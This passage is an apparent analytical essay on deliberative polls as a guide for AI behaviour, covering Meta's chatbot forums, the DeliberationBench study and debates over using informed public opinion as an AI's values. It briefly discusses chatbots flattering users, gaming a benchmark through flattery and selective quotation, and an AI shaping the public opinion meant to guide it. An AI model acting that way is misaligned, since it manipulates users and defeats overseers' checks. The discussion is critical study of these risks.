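| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 5.08 → 4.02 (−1.15*) | 4.14 → 3.23 (−0.46) | 5.04 → 4.34 (−0.49*) | 5.11 → 4.15 (−0.60*) |
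| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 7.95 → 8.27 (+0.57*) | 7.60 → 7.84 (+0.33) | 7.32 → 8.15 (+0.99*) | 6.98 → 7.50 (+0.51*) |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed | 3.94 → 3.32 (−0.52*) | 2.76 → 2.07 (−0.19) | 3.20 → 2.78 (−0.23) | 3.30 → 2.76 (−0.42) |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 6.14 → 6.54 (+0.24) | 5.91 → 5.96 (+0.30) | 5.38 → 6.27 (+0.70*) | 5.56 → 5.66 (−0.30) |
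| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 7.71 → 7.98 (+0.32) | 8.23 → 7.94 (−0.43*) | 7.35 → 7.62 (+0.24) | 7.50 → 7.55 (+0.25) |

Opinions changed most clearly on using people's past conversations without telling them. In the United States, opposition rose from 36 to 52 percent. Brazilian participants started 0.67 points less favorable than the control group and moved further from it, so a drift back toward typical answers cannot explain their change.

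Participants' ratings of making chatbots humanlike without informing the user fell significantly in all four countries, but the fall was significantly larger than the control group's only in Brazil. The 1,108 people in the control groups had also said they were interested in taking part. Perhaps answering questions about chatbots, or reading about them in the news that month, was enough to make people warier without deliberation.

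Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control group on 36 measures in each of four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 are statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Spain accounts for 11 of the significant results and the United States for four. So deliberation changed some opinions about chatbots, but on most questions any effect was too small to detect.

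Some of the significant effects are doubtful too. The largest effect in Germany was 1.01 points, on whether chatbots should draw mainly on the user's national organizations for information. German participants started 0.70 points below the control group on this question, so part of their rise may have been a return to more typical answers.

Deliberation brought the four countries closer together on whether chatbots should present the perspectives of international organizations even where these conflict with local ones. Participants' approval ranged from 47 percent (Spain) to 70 percent (Brazil) before the weekend and from 55 to 63 percent afterward. But Spain and Germany moved further apart on humanlike chatbots in general, with support rising from 38 to 54 percent in Spain and falling from 42 to 40 percent in Germany.

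Chang and colleagues go too far in calling the participants highly representative and the results generalizable to each country's population. The survey company YouGov drew the sample from panels that people choose to join, and only 9.4 percent of the people it interviewed took part. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education (and by race in the United States), but this would not correct for an unusual interest in AI. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

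By the end, that share had risen to about 72 percent. The event therefore included some experience with a chatbot, which is a reasonable way to learn about one, as well as briefings and discussion. The share of participants who thought AI in general had a positive impact also rose, by 4 to 9 points depending on the country.

### Later polls on agents and regulation

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user rather than only answering questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and 1,033 people in control groups. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, adapt to the user's culture and respond to emotional cues, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy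 Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. They also consistently favored transparency and user control. The lab's summaries do not include percentages, so they do not show whether participants reached these views by deliberating or already held them.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents that involved Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than infer them from location or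 language.

These conclusions are plausible, but people might give similar answers in an ordinary poll, because few would object to a safeguard when the question mentions no drawback. Questions about trade-offs are more informative, such as how much delay people would accept from an agent that keeps asking for approval. Meta says participants considered difficult trade-offs like this, but neither organization's summary shows how opinions on them changed.

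The Stanford lab has announced another industry-wide forum for later in 2026, with more companies. No results seem to be public as of early October. The lab's *AI Wearables* covers two more Meta forums about privacy and devices such as smart glasses, with 300 people in the United States and 250 in India. The lab also lists a poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the reliability of information, in *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*.

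In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab describes an October 2025 poll on what the law should require of companies. The participants, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, considered proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act. The act covers algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets an apartment, rather than chatbots. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use these systems. The national control group had 273 people and the Colorado control group had 67.

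The lab's summary covers this poll's design but not the changes in opinion, though the sample sizes allow an estimate of the smallest effect it could detect. In the American part of the 2023 forum, with 393 participants and 238 controls, effects on the ten-point ratings had to be about half a point to reach statistical significance. If individual answers vary as much in this poll, the threshold would be slightly higher for the national sample and about 1.1 points for Colorado alone, nearly twice the largest American effect in 2023. Finding no significant change in Colorado would therefore be very weak evidence that opinions there had stayed the same.

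### Who sets the agenda and what companies promise

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned deliberative projects, how the companies designed and ran them, and what came of them. It also compares the projects with the broader aspirations of deliberative democracy. These are good questions to ask about Meta's forums, because a company can run a fair discussion of a question it chose for its own convenience.

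Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. The Stanford lab directed the design in collaboration with Meta and the Behavioral Insights Team, and an advisory committee checked the briefing. Outsiders cannot tell from this how many of the 38 proposals Meta suggested or rejected. The proposals covered how chatbots should behave, including what data they may use and whether they may be offensive or romantic. They did not cover whether a company should release a chatbot, how it may earn money from one, or who is liable if it harms someone. The Colorado poll did cover liability, and the lab mentions no company partner in its description of that poll.

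The 2023 results seem mixed for Meta. Participants turned against the secret use of their conversations, which Meta might have preferred to allow because it has a large business in personalized advertising. But they also became more supportive of personalization with consent. The proposals did not distinguish real consent from clicking through a screen without reading it, so a company could cite this result to defend a consent screen that most users don't read.

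The 2025 forum spread control among six companies and had outside organizations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, check the briefing. Some of the people who checked it also spoke on the expert panels. The Collective Intelligence Project announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had convened the forum with Stanford and the companies, and had developed a round of its own surveys in close partnership with them. This overlap need not have made the briefing unfair, but a checker with no other role in the event would be more reassuring. In its announcement, Stanford names the companies but does not say how they shared the cost.

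Before the 2023 results came out, a representative of Meta told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but added that the company was still working out how to use such input. After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it acts on the results and to support independent researchers who would evaluate the data. The Stanford lab promised to hold calls with past participants to explain what Meta had done. These commitments to report and explain are a real improvement on silence, but they do not oblige Meta to follow any result or to give reasons for rejecting one.

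The companies' reactions to the 2025 forum were vaguer. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which she described as existing company priorities. A company naming a plan it had dropped because of the forum would be a stronger sign of influence.

*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) partly defends such projects. It describes the early efforts of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly imperfect, but argues that they help companies learn how to consult the public and may lead to something with more impact. This defense is reasonable for a first attempt but becomes weaker with each further forum, and Meta has now held several.

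### How DeliberationBench works

Chatbots also influence their users' political views, and people disagree about when this is harmful. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose deliberative polls as the standard for judging this influence. They reason that people who disagree about taxes might still agree that a balanced briefing and a discussion with opponents are a fair way to change someone's mind. If a chatbot moves opinion much as a deliberative poll does, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable.

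Their experiment had five steps:

1. They took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls: America in One Room (2019), its later editions on climate and on democratic reform, and the American part of Meta's 2023 forum. The Meta forum supplied six of the 12 topics.
2. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each rated the proposals on one randomly chosen topic from 0 to 10.
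3. They randomly assigned each person to one of six language models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.
4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model. The rest talked to it about travel. Discussions of the topic lasted about ten minutes on average, and participants sent between two and ten messages.
5. Everyone rated the proposals again. The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the average change in the original poll.

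The travel conversations are a control. Many of the proposals are about chatbots, so people might change their opinions simply because they had just used one.

Among people who discussed the topic, about 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views, and individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, counting moves in either direction. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the conversations. This association was significant for both the political (p = 0.02) and chatbot questions (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no significant association in the travel group (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

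They conclude that discussing the topic itself caused the similarity. This is probably right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the travel group was only a third as large. Its averages were therefore noisier, and an association of the same strength would have been harder to detect. Testing directly whether the two associations differ would give better evidence.

The six models had similar influence, and no difference between them was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Hewitt and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot and say that the tests will need to be repeated on later models.

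### The same average, a different effect on partisans

In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans on these proposals narrowed by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). The gap hardly changed in the conversations with language models, widening by 0.03 (p = 0.71). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the conversations, but less spread out in the polls. The greater spread might not be due to the discussions, because the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07).

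A made-up example with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans shows how the averages can agree when the effects on the two parties do not.

| | Before | After a deliberative poll | After a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' average | 8 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Republicans' average | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Overall average | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gap between the parties | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Both methods raise average support by half a point. But the poll brings the parties together, and the chat moves everyone up equally.

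Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. A Republican in a discussion group has to answer Democrats who disagree with him, while a chatbot may help him put his existing opinion into better words. The researchers did not test this explanation. The conversations were also far shorter than the polls, and ten minutes of talking with a Democrat might not have narrowed the gap either. Giving some people a short online conversation with a member of the other party would help to separate the two explanations.

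### What the correlation leaves out

A correlation measures whether the proposals that gained the most support in one setting also gained the most in the other. It doesn't measure whether the changes were similar in size, and it can miss differences in their direction. If a poll moves three proposals by −0.2, +0.4 and +1.0 points, a chatbot that moves them by −0.02, +0.04 and +0.10 has a perfect correlation with it, despite having almost no effect. So does a chatbot that moves them by −1.0, −0.4 and +0.2, although it lowers support for the second proposal and the poll raised it.

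The correlation also cannot show why opinions moved. A poll participant may have heard a good argument from a nurse in her group, while a chatbot user may have accepted a confident summary without thinking about it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms could be very different. They call their benchmark procedural because it relies on people accepting the process of a deliberative poll. But they compare outcomes, and a chatbot could produce the same outcome by a process nobody would accept.

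Chatbots and deliberative polls might also share a bias. Educated professionals write most of the briefings, speak on most of the panels, and write much of the text that language models learn from. The correlation could come partly from a shared outlook, as could the agreement between deliberative polls and statistical simulations. The models may also have learned the poll results, since Stanford had published them before the experiment.

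The poll results that the chatbots are supposed to match are noisy. Only four of the 36 American measures in the Meta forum changed significantly more than in the control group, so many of the changes may be close to zero. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this noise makes the correlation look weaker than it is, which strengthens their main finding. But it also makes a chatbot's disagreement with the poll on any single proposal poor evidence against the chatbot.

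They also left out issues on which the facts had changed since the polls, such as immigration. That was sensible, but opinion in Dallas moved furthest on immigration, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether chatbots would reproduce the largest effects of deliberation.

### Why it should not be a training target

Developers train language models by rewarding some outputs over others, so they could in principle reward a model for moving users' opinions as the polls did. Hewitt and colleagues advise against this. A model could match the polls and still influence people in an unacceptable way, and sometimes it might influence them better than a poll would. For example, a chatbot might draw on a study of nuclear safety published after the 2021 climate poll and rightly move people in the opposite direction from the poll. A developer that penalized it for this would train it to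 withhold useful information.

They recommend investigating each large disagreement individually. A disagreement that benefits the company behind the model would be especially worrying, for example if a company's chatbot made people more relaxed about the company using their data. The benchmark is poorly suited to detecting this in Meta's case, because Meta commissioned the forum that supplied half of the topics and also makes Llama 4 Scout, one of the six models. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but an independent poll on chatbots would be a better standard for judging Meta's.

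Training on the benchmark would also destroy its value as evidence. It has only 65 proposals, all public, so a model could learn to push users toward the right average on each one through flattery or selective quotation. The model would then get an excellent score by using the methods the benchmark is supposed to detect.

Hewitt and colleagues also note that all the data come from Americans, that the ideal behind deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and that poll results go out of date, especially on AI. These limits would be serious for a target that a company applied to users everywhere, but they matter less for an occasional check on how models influence Americans.

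### Using language models in place of participants

A language model could also simulate a participant. A researcher would give it the briefing and one person's age, occupation and first set of answers, then ask it to predict that person's answers after deliberation. If the predictions were accurate, researchers could simulate an event hundreds of times with different briefings and speakers, which they can rarely afford to do with people.

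The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps groups find common ground, does something related but easier. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Each member of a small group first writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them, and a second predicts how much each member would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member, combines the rankings as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticize it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

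Participants endorsed these statements more than ones written by human mediators, and the simulated election contributed most to this result. So a language model can predict people's preferences well enough to be useful for this purpose. But the model predicts how someone who has just explained her opinion will react to a statement. Its success is little evidence that it could predict what she would think after three days of argument with strangers, which is much harder.

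It is unclear whether anyone has tested simulated participants against the final opinions in a real deliberative poll. Such a test needs to compare the simulation with a simple forecast that nobody's opinion will change. This forecast is hard to beat. For the 26 proposals with published average ratings in the American part of the 2023 Meta forum, it would have been wrong by only about 0.26 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 points, even a perfect forecast of the average change among Americans like the participants would have missed by about 0.12 points, because only 393 people took part. A simulation would therefore need an average error below 0.26 points to be worth using, and could not be expected to get much below 0.12.

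Researchers should test a simulation by comparing the changes in ratings it predicts with the actual changes. Correlating predicted final ratings with real ones can make a simulation look better than it is. Proposals that are popular before deliberation are nearly always popular afterward, so a forecast of no change would also correlate highly. Researchers should also compare changes separately for groups such as Democrats and Republicans, since DeliberationBench shows that a match on the average can hide differences at the group level.

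The simulated event should also be one that the model cannot have read about, and the 2026 industry forum is a good candidate. Researchers could publish their predictions after the first survey and before the companies release the results. Anyone could then check whether the model's predictions were more accurate than assuming that nobody's views would change.

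## Whether informed public opinion can serve as an AI's value target

Suppose a company builds a robot that looks after old people at home. A woman has a bad fall and tells the robot not to call an ambulance. The company has to decide in advance whether the robot should call one anyway. Some people think a competent adult may refuse help, and others think a machine should never leave her on the floor. An advocate of deliberative polling could offer the company this argument:

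1. People disagree about values, but many would accept the result of a fair procedure for settling the disagreement.
2. A deliberative poll comes close to such a procedure, because a random sample of the public hears both sides before answering.
3. Anyone can observe its result, whereas nobody can observe what humanity would want under CEV.
4. So an AI could take its guidance from deliberative polls.

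The alternatives are not very attractive. If the company's staff decide, they impose their own values on customers. An ordinary poll would mostly collect the views of people who have never thought about the question.

### Whether people would accept the result

In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) asked about 1,000 Americans how society should settle moral disagreements. Respondents rated seven mechanisms for arriving at a good social policy, such as a representative body, very long thought, or a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. They rated the same mechanisms again for an imaginary society whose members are smarter than anyone alive today and want to find the best solution. They then imagined that the mechanism had reached the opposite of their own moral view, first in general and then on abortion.

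Respondents agreed less with the mechanisms when the result contradicted their views on abortion, but on average they still agreed with six of the seven. The exception was a policy that their friends and family agree with. Hobbhahn and colleagues infer that developers should align AI with a mechanism for resolving moral conflicts rather than with particular moral beliefs, because more people would support this.

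These survey results are weak evidence that people would accept a procedure that went against them. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge, and these respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Most of them also expected the mechanisms to produce results a bit closer to their own views. None of the seven mechanisms was a deliberative poll, in which the participants are no wiser than their neighbors.

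In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found less agreement when the people deciding had different moral or political views from the respondent. Agreement was also much lower when benevolent AIs replaced the wise humans in an otherwise identical description. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe suggest that people will give power to a mechanism as long as they trust the humans who control it. That would favor a deliberative poll, in which people reach the conclusions, over CEV, in which an AI works them out. But the survey did not ask about an AI that acts on conclusions people have reached.

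The same researchers then asked 1,000 Americans which values developers should put into smarter-than-human assistants, government advisers and robots. *Aligned with who* concludes that the current default way of choosing an AI's values would lead to the option respondents liked least, and that people may be open to AIs aligned with procedures for finding better values.

### Why a random sample should decide

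Someone who wants a fair procedure may still doubt that it should be a deliberative poll. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that people who defend democratic methods by their consequences must show that consulting the public would make people better off, and that leaving the decision to those who know most could not bring the same benefits. This is hard to show for anyone who turned to democracy because she was unsure which values are right, since she needs some view about values to judge one outcome better than another.

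The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a similar problem about deliberative polls in particular. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that if deliberation matters because it leads to better answers, there is no reason to insist on a representative sample. Organizers could add foreigners for diversity, exclude citizens who are likely to be biased, as courts do with jurors, or ask experts. A panel of doctors and nurses would know more about falls than a random sample would.

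A deliberative poll is a better guide to trade-offs between values than to mainly technical questions. When the question is about an old woman's medical care, organizers can leave the medical facts to the briefing. The random sample's judgment has the most authority on how much it matters that she decides for herself.

A deliberative poll records its participants' answers, but what an informed public would say is still an inference. Critics can at least examine the sample, read the briefing and repeat the event. They cannot do any of this with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) before an AI carries it out.

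### Four uses of a result

"Guidance" could mean several things, and some of them demand much more of the poll than others.

The company could treat the poll's result as the target itself, so that the robot calls the ambulance if most participants say it should. This is justified only if the sample and briefing were sound, the organizers correctly identified why opinions changed, and a settled answer exists. The organizers must also have asked the right question, and informed majority opinion must be what the robot ought to follow. When opinion is closely divided, an error of a few points can reverse what the robot does.

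A less ambitious option is to use the poll only to set limits. The company chooses the robot's goals in some other way, but forbids any action that, say, 75 percent of participants oppose after deliberating. The poll then only has to identify actions that an informed public would broadly reject, and a 5-point error doesn't change the result if opposition is at 90 percent. However, a high threshold still permits many actions that most participants oppose. In Meta's 2023 forum, 52 percent of American participants opposed letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, even after deliberating, so a 75 percent threshold would have allowed it. The limits also cover only the actions participants were asked about.

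Developers could also use deliberative polls as data to calibrate a model of human reflection. The model would learn how opinions change when people hear more facts and arguments, then estimate what people would think about questions no poll has covered. For this use, the changes in opinion and their causes matter more than the final percentages. If 10 points of a 15-point shift came from a speaker's charm, a model trained on the whole shift would wrongly attribute those 10 points to reflection. Errors that recur at every event would do the most damage, because the model would learn them as general facts about how people reflect, while one bad event among a hundred good ones would have little effect.

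Finally, participants could choose the reflection procedure. Organizers would ask them how an AI should work out what people want, including how much time and information it should assume people have, how it should treat minorities, and when it should stop and ask. The poll would not need to settle any question about ambulances, but participants would have to understand what each procedure would lead to, which is hard to explain in a weekend. Somebody would also have to decide whether a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly or a legislature should choose the procedure. That decision may not matter much if all three would choose roughly the same one, but if each would choose one that favored itself, the poll would not settle which procedure the AI should use.

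### Proposals for deliberative alignment

The most ambitious published proposal for using deliberation to supply the target is *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), by Konya, Turan and colleagues. They want the most powerful systems, both AIs and institutions such as governments, to act on the "will of humanity", because they believe humanity should be able to choose its own future. They define a person's will as her final deliberate judgments about all possible futures, which determine what she voluntarily does, and the will of humanity as the set of everyone's wills. They call for a public, universally legitimate measurement of this will, institutions that use it, and powerful AI systems aligned with it. Under their proposal, a system that affects only one town should answer to that town's will.

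Konya and colleagues say that a set of individual wills does not yield a decision until someone chooses a rule for combining them, and they don't take a position on which rule is right. The choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose 65 of 100 people rate a future in which robots always call the ambulance 6 out of 10, and the other 35 rate it 0. All 100 give a 5 to a future in which each robot asks its owner's wishes in advance. The robots that always call would win a majority vote, because 65 people prefer them, but the robots that ask have the higher average rating, 5 compared with 3.9.

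Their definition also fits deliberative polls less well than it might seem. A person's will consists of judgments she has actually reached. If someone stayed at home, the opinion she would have formed at the event doesn't seem to be part of her will, so a poll of a few hundred people would measure only their will.

Other researchers want deliberation to inform decisions without making them. Revel and Pénigaud compare collective judgments produced with the help of AI to compasses, which show possible directions while people choose the route. They warn against using these judgments for binding decisions, or to justify a decision politicians have already made. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, would have language models summarize, translate and moderate discussions among very large numbers of people, but keep the models at a distance from formal decisions. They argue that cost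 limits even well-funded deliberative polls to a few hundred participants. Meta's first full forum, with over 6,000, suggests that the limit is already less strict online.

These proposals would help an elected government more directly than they would help a robot, which has to act when its owner falls. A developer could still use the result as one consideration in writing the robot's rules and publish the reasons for any departure from it.

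Other researchers try to avoid a single answer. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment, which aims to accommodate differing and conflicting values, and collective constitutional AI, which trains models on a particular population's values. It finds that tools for large-scale pluralistic alignment are still badly lacking.

### Which figure the robot should follow

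In a hypothetical deliberative poll, 500 participants consider a rule that the robot should call an ambulance after a bad fall even if its owner objects. Support is 50 percent before the event, 65 percent at the end and 58 percent three months later, the same figures as for felons' voting rights in the Democratic Reform poll.

The 50 percent figure is the best estimate of what the public thinks now. The company needs it to predict how many customers will be angry, but deliberation was supposed to improve on it. The better estimate of informed opinion is 65 percent if support fell because participants had forgotten the arguments, and 58 percent if it fell because a speaker's influence had worn off or they had found reasons to reconsider. Without evidence about the cause, the company should treat informed support as somewhere between the two, allowing for the usual errors from sampling and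 from people who refused to attend.

This range is precise enough for some decisions. Both figures are majorities, and neither is close to the 75 percent that might justify forbidding the robot to do otherwise. But if the company had promised to adopt any rule with 60 percent support, it would have to find out why support fell before it could act.

The company also has to decide what to do about the 35 to 42 percent who think the robot should obey its owner. They heard the same briefing and experts as everyone else, so the company shouldn't assume they misunderstood the issue. In this case they can have what they want, because different robots can follow different rules. Suppose the robot calls by default, but its owner can change the setting beforehand, and a third of those who disagree with the default change it. The table shows how many of every 100 owners would have a robot that acts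 against their informed wishes.

| Policy | If informed support is 58% | If informed support is 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot calls | 42 | 35 |
| Robots call unless the owner changes the setting | 28 | 23 |
| Robots obey unless the owner changes the setting | 39 | 43 |

With either figure, the best of the three policies is to make the majority's preference the default and let owners who disagree change the setting. The company might do even better by asking every owner for their preference when it delivers the robot.

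Some rules can't vary from person to person. A city's ambulance service has to decide whether to respond to robots' calls when the owner objects, and it can hardly have a different policy for each address. The majority may have to prevail in such cases, but 58 percent in a poll that most people never heard of is a weak justification for overruling the rest.

### Models as delegates and trustees

Many of an AI's decisions will concern questions that no poll has covered, so the AI will have to estimate what people want. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who does what her constituents say they want, and a trustee, who uses her own judgment about what is good for them. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would make an AI something like a trustee.

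They had GPT-4o write 100 biographies of imaginary Americans. Four models then voted on policy proposals on behalf of each one. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be after a yes or a no, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated the vote from these estimates. One version used six five-year periods and gave later ones less weight. A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term score:

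U = (1 − w) · short-term score + w · long-term score

Here *w* is the weight on the long term. Suppose that for a truck driver, a carbon tax scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and no tax scores 60 and 50. The weighted scores are 40 + 40*w* for the tax and 60 − 10*w* for no tax, so the trustee votes for the tax if *w* is above 0.4. As a delegate, the model might well predict that the driver would vote against it.

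Fulay and colleagues found that trustees who gave more weight to the long term generally voted more in line with experts on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. On contested subjects, they moved toward the position the model took when it was not answering on anyone's behalf, which was usually liberal. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 percent with delegates to 92 percent with trustees, and support for universal health care from about 65 to 99 percent. The shifts were especially large for Republican and lower-income profiles.

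The direction of these shifts doesn't prove bias, because opinion in Dallas also became more favorable to immigrants after deliberation. Their sizes are more suspicious, because the trustees moved about equally far on immigration and health care, whereas participants in Dallas moved about five times as far on immigration. This comparison is rough because the proposals and scales were different.

The trustees also disagreed with one another. When asked whether employers and colleges may consider race and gender to increase diversity, Claude Haiku voted yes for 26 percent of the profiles and GPT-4o mini for 95 percent. On higher tariffs, which most economists oppose, the trustee role raised support from 63 to 99 percent in Claude Sonnet and cut it from 64 to 3 percent in GPT-4o mini. The models voted on behalf of the same people in each case, so at least one must have been badly wrong about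 their interests. These models are old, and newer ones may agree more, but agreement would not show that they were right.

No real person took part in this experiment, so it cannot show whether either role serves people well. Researchers could test trustees, like simulated participants, against the final answers in a real deliberative poll. If a trustee moved much further than the participants, the difference would need a better justification than the trustee's own default.

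### Objections to relying on the result

A weekend is very little reflection compared with the years of growth that CEV imagines. This may not matter for the robot, since participants can learn the main facts about falls in an afternoon. It matters far more for a question such as whether humanity should let machines replace most human work. Researchers could test whether a weekend is enough by asking some participants to continue deliberating for six months. If support was 65 percent after the weekend and stayed close to that, a weekend would seem a reasonable substitute for longer reflection on that question, but not if support fell to 40 percent and then rose to 70.

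Participants also choose among options that someone else has written. A poll about ambulances would not reveal it even if most people preferred that the robot phone the woman's daughter, or wait ten minutes and ask again. Organizers can reduce this problem by letting participants propose options on the first day, but they can't remove it, because an AI will meet thousands of situations that nobody listed. For example, the poll doesn't cover what the robot should do if its owner burns her hand. This is a serious problem for using the results as the target itself, and a smaller one for using them to calibrate a model that can generalize.

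Learning facts may not change people's values. In the first survey by Hobbhahn and colleagues, most respondents who thought early abortion was not immoral said they would not change their minds even given strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. More than 80 percent of respondents thought they were unlikely to change a moral belief in the next ten years. They might change their minds more than they expect, because people are not very good at predicting such things and participants in a deliberative poll also hear what a rule would mean for others. But some disagreements will surely remain however much people learn. A poll can identify these, which helps a designer decide where to let users choose, but it gives her no reason to think that the larger side is right.

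Poll results also go out of date. Participants may have supported the ambulance rule assuming that one call in three would be a false alarm. If better sensors reduce this to one in twenty, support might rise. Organizers can put an expiry date on each result and repeat the poll, as governments do with elections. The objection is much harder to answer if a powerful AI takes actions that nobody can undo, because a new poll would come too late.

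An informed majority can also be wrong, or can vote to treat a minority badly. A philosopher who thinks moral truth consists in what people would accept on reflection may deny that a fully reflective majority could be wrong, but even she should admit that a majority can be wrong after a weekend of deliberation. One remedy is to protect some rights from being overridden by the poll. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, points out that constitutional democracies already do something similar by letting people challenge a majority's decision in court when it affects their fundamental rights. If an AI's values were set this way, somebody would have to choose the protected rights, and a deliberative poll could not be the only source of those values.

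The last objection concerns what happens when an AI or its developer tries to achieve a good result. Training a chatbot to reproduce poll results could reward flattery and selective quotation, as the discussion of DeliberationBench showed. Polls that determine what an AI may do also give its developer a reason to slant the briefing. For example, the robot company would gain from a favorable briefing if it could sell a cheaper model once 60 percent of participants supported it. An AI that writes the briefings or moderates the groups could shape the opinions that are supposed to guide it, perhaps without anyone intending this. Independent organizers, human checks on the briefing, and polls whose results the developer doesn't see until it has finished training would help.

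### Lafont's objection and Fishkin's answer

Even if the poll had none of these faults, Lafont would deny that its result can bind the public. The sample's opinions resemble everyone else's before the event, but they may be very different by the end, because the participants have learned and argued while the rest of the country has not. If the sample then makes the decision, people must obey conclusions that nobody has persuaded them to accept. Lafont thinks it would be a usurpation to call its decision the voice of the people.

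Someone who didn't take part in a deliberative poll can't assume that she would have joined the majority. Some participants heard the same arguments and ended up in the minority, and she might have done the same. Lafont calls it politically blind to defer to a decision without reason to expect it to match what one would decide on reflection. Accepting whatever most of a random sample decides is blind in this sense, but voting with a party that shares one's values isn't, even for a voter who knows nothing about the issue. If the sample approves gene editing of human embryos, it may have judged that the risks are small, or that the benefits outweigh large risks. A person who knows only the verdict can obey it, but she can't adopt it as her own view because she doesn't know which of her other beliefs to revise.

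Fishkin answers that outsiders need not defer blindly, because they can learn why participants changed their minds. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for privatizing the pension system fell from 69 to 29 percent. He attributes the drop to participants realizing that they would bear the investment risk themselves. A worker who hears this can ask whether she wants to bear that risk. Fishkin adds that a society has to make some decision, and that policy-makers who want to consult the public must choose between its opinion before considering the issue and its opinion afterward. The later opinion is preferable for the same reason that a jury should hear the trial before reaching a verdict.

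Fishkin also agrees that polling a sample is second best to having everyone deliberate. In 2004 he and Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay everyone to deliberate in their own communities. Lafont replies that giving power to a random few brings mass deliberation no closer. She would instead give the poll's results to citizens. A minority could use them to show that people come round to its view when they hear the arguments, and voters could read the participants' reasons before a referendum.

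Fishkin is more convincing about what a government should listen to, at least if it remains free to reject the advice. His answer about reasons is weaker. Europolis and Omagh show how hard it is to establish why participants changed their minds, so the reason outsiders hear may only be the organizers' interpretation. And once the worker in Osaka has weighed the risk herself, she is relying on her own judgment and no longer on the poll, as Lafont points out.

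Lafont's objection applies most strongly to AI when the poll result is itself the AI's target. People who dislike a law can campaign against it and vote out the government that passed it. They may have no such remedy against an AI that acts on what they would supposedly think, and the AI could dismiss their protests as uninformed. CEV faces the same objection, since the people whose wishes it predicts have not been persuaded of anything either. The objection is weaker when the result serves as a limit, which mostly stops an AI from doing things to people, and weaker still when the result is used for calibration, because the poll then decides nothing by itself.

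Fishkin's point that somebody must decide is also weaker for many AI systems. Pensions need one national policy, but each care robot can follow its owner's instructions. Where a single rule is unavoidable, he could fairly say that the current alternative to polling is often a company deciding without asking anyone. A legislature could make that decision instead, with the poll as advice, and people who disagreed could then try to change it.

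Developers should not try to meet Lafont's demand by letting an AI persuade the public of the poll's conclusions. An AI that talks to hundreds of millions of people could do this and then cite their agreement as proof that it was doing what they wanted.
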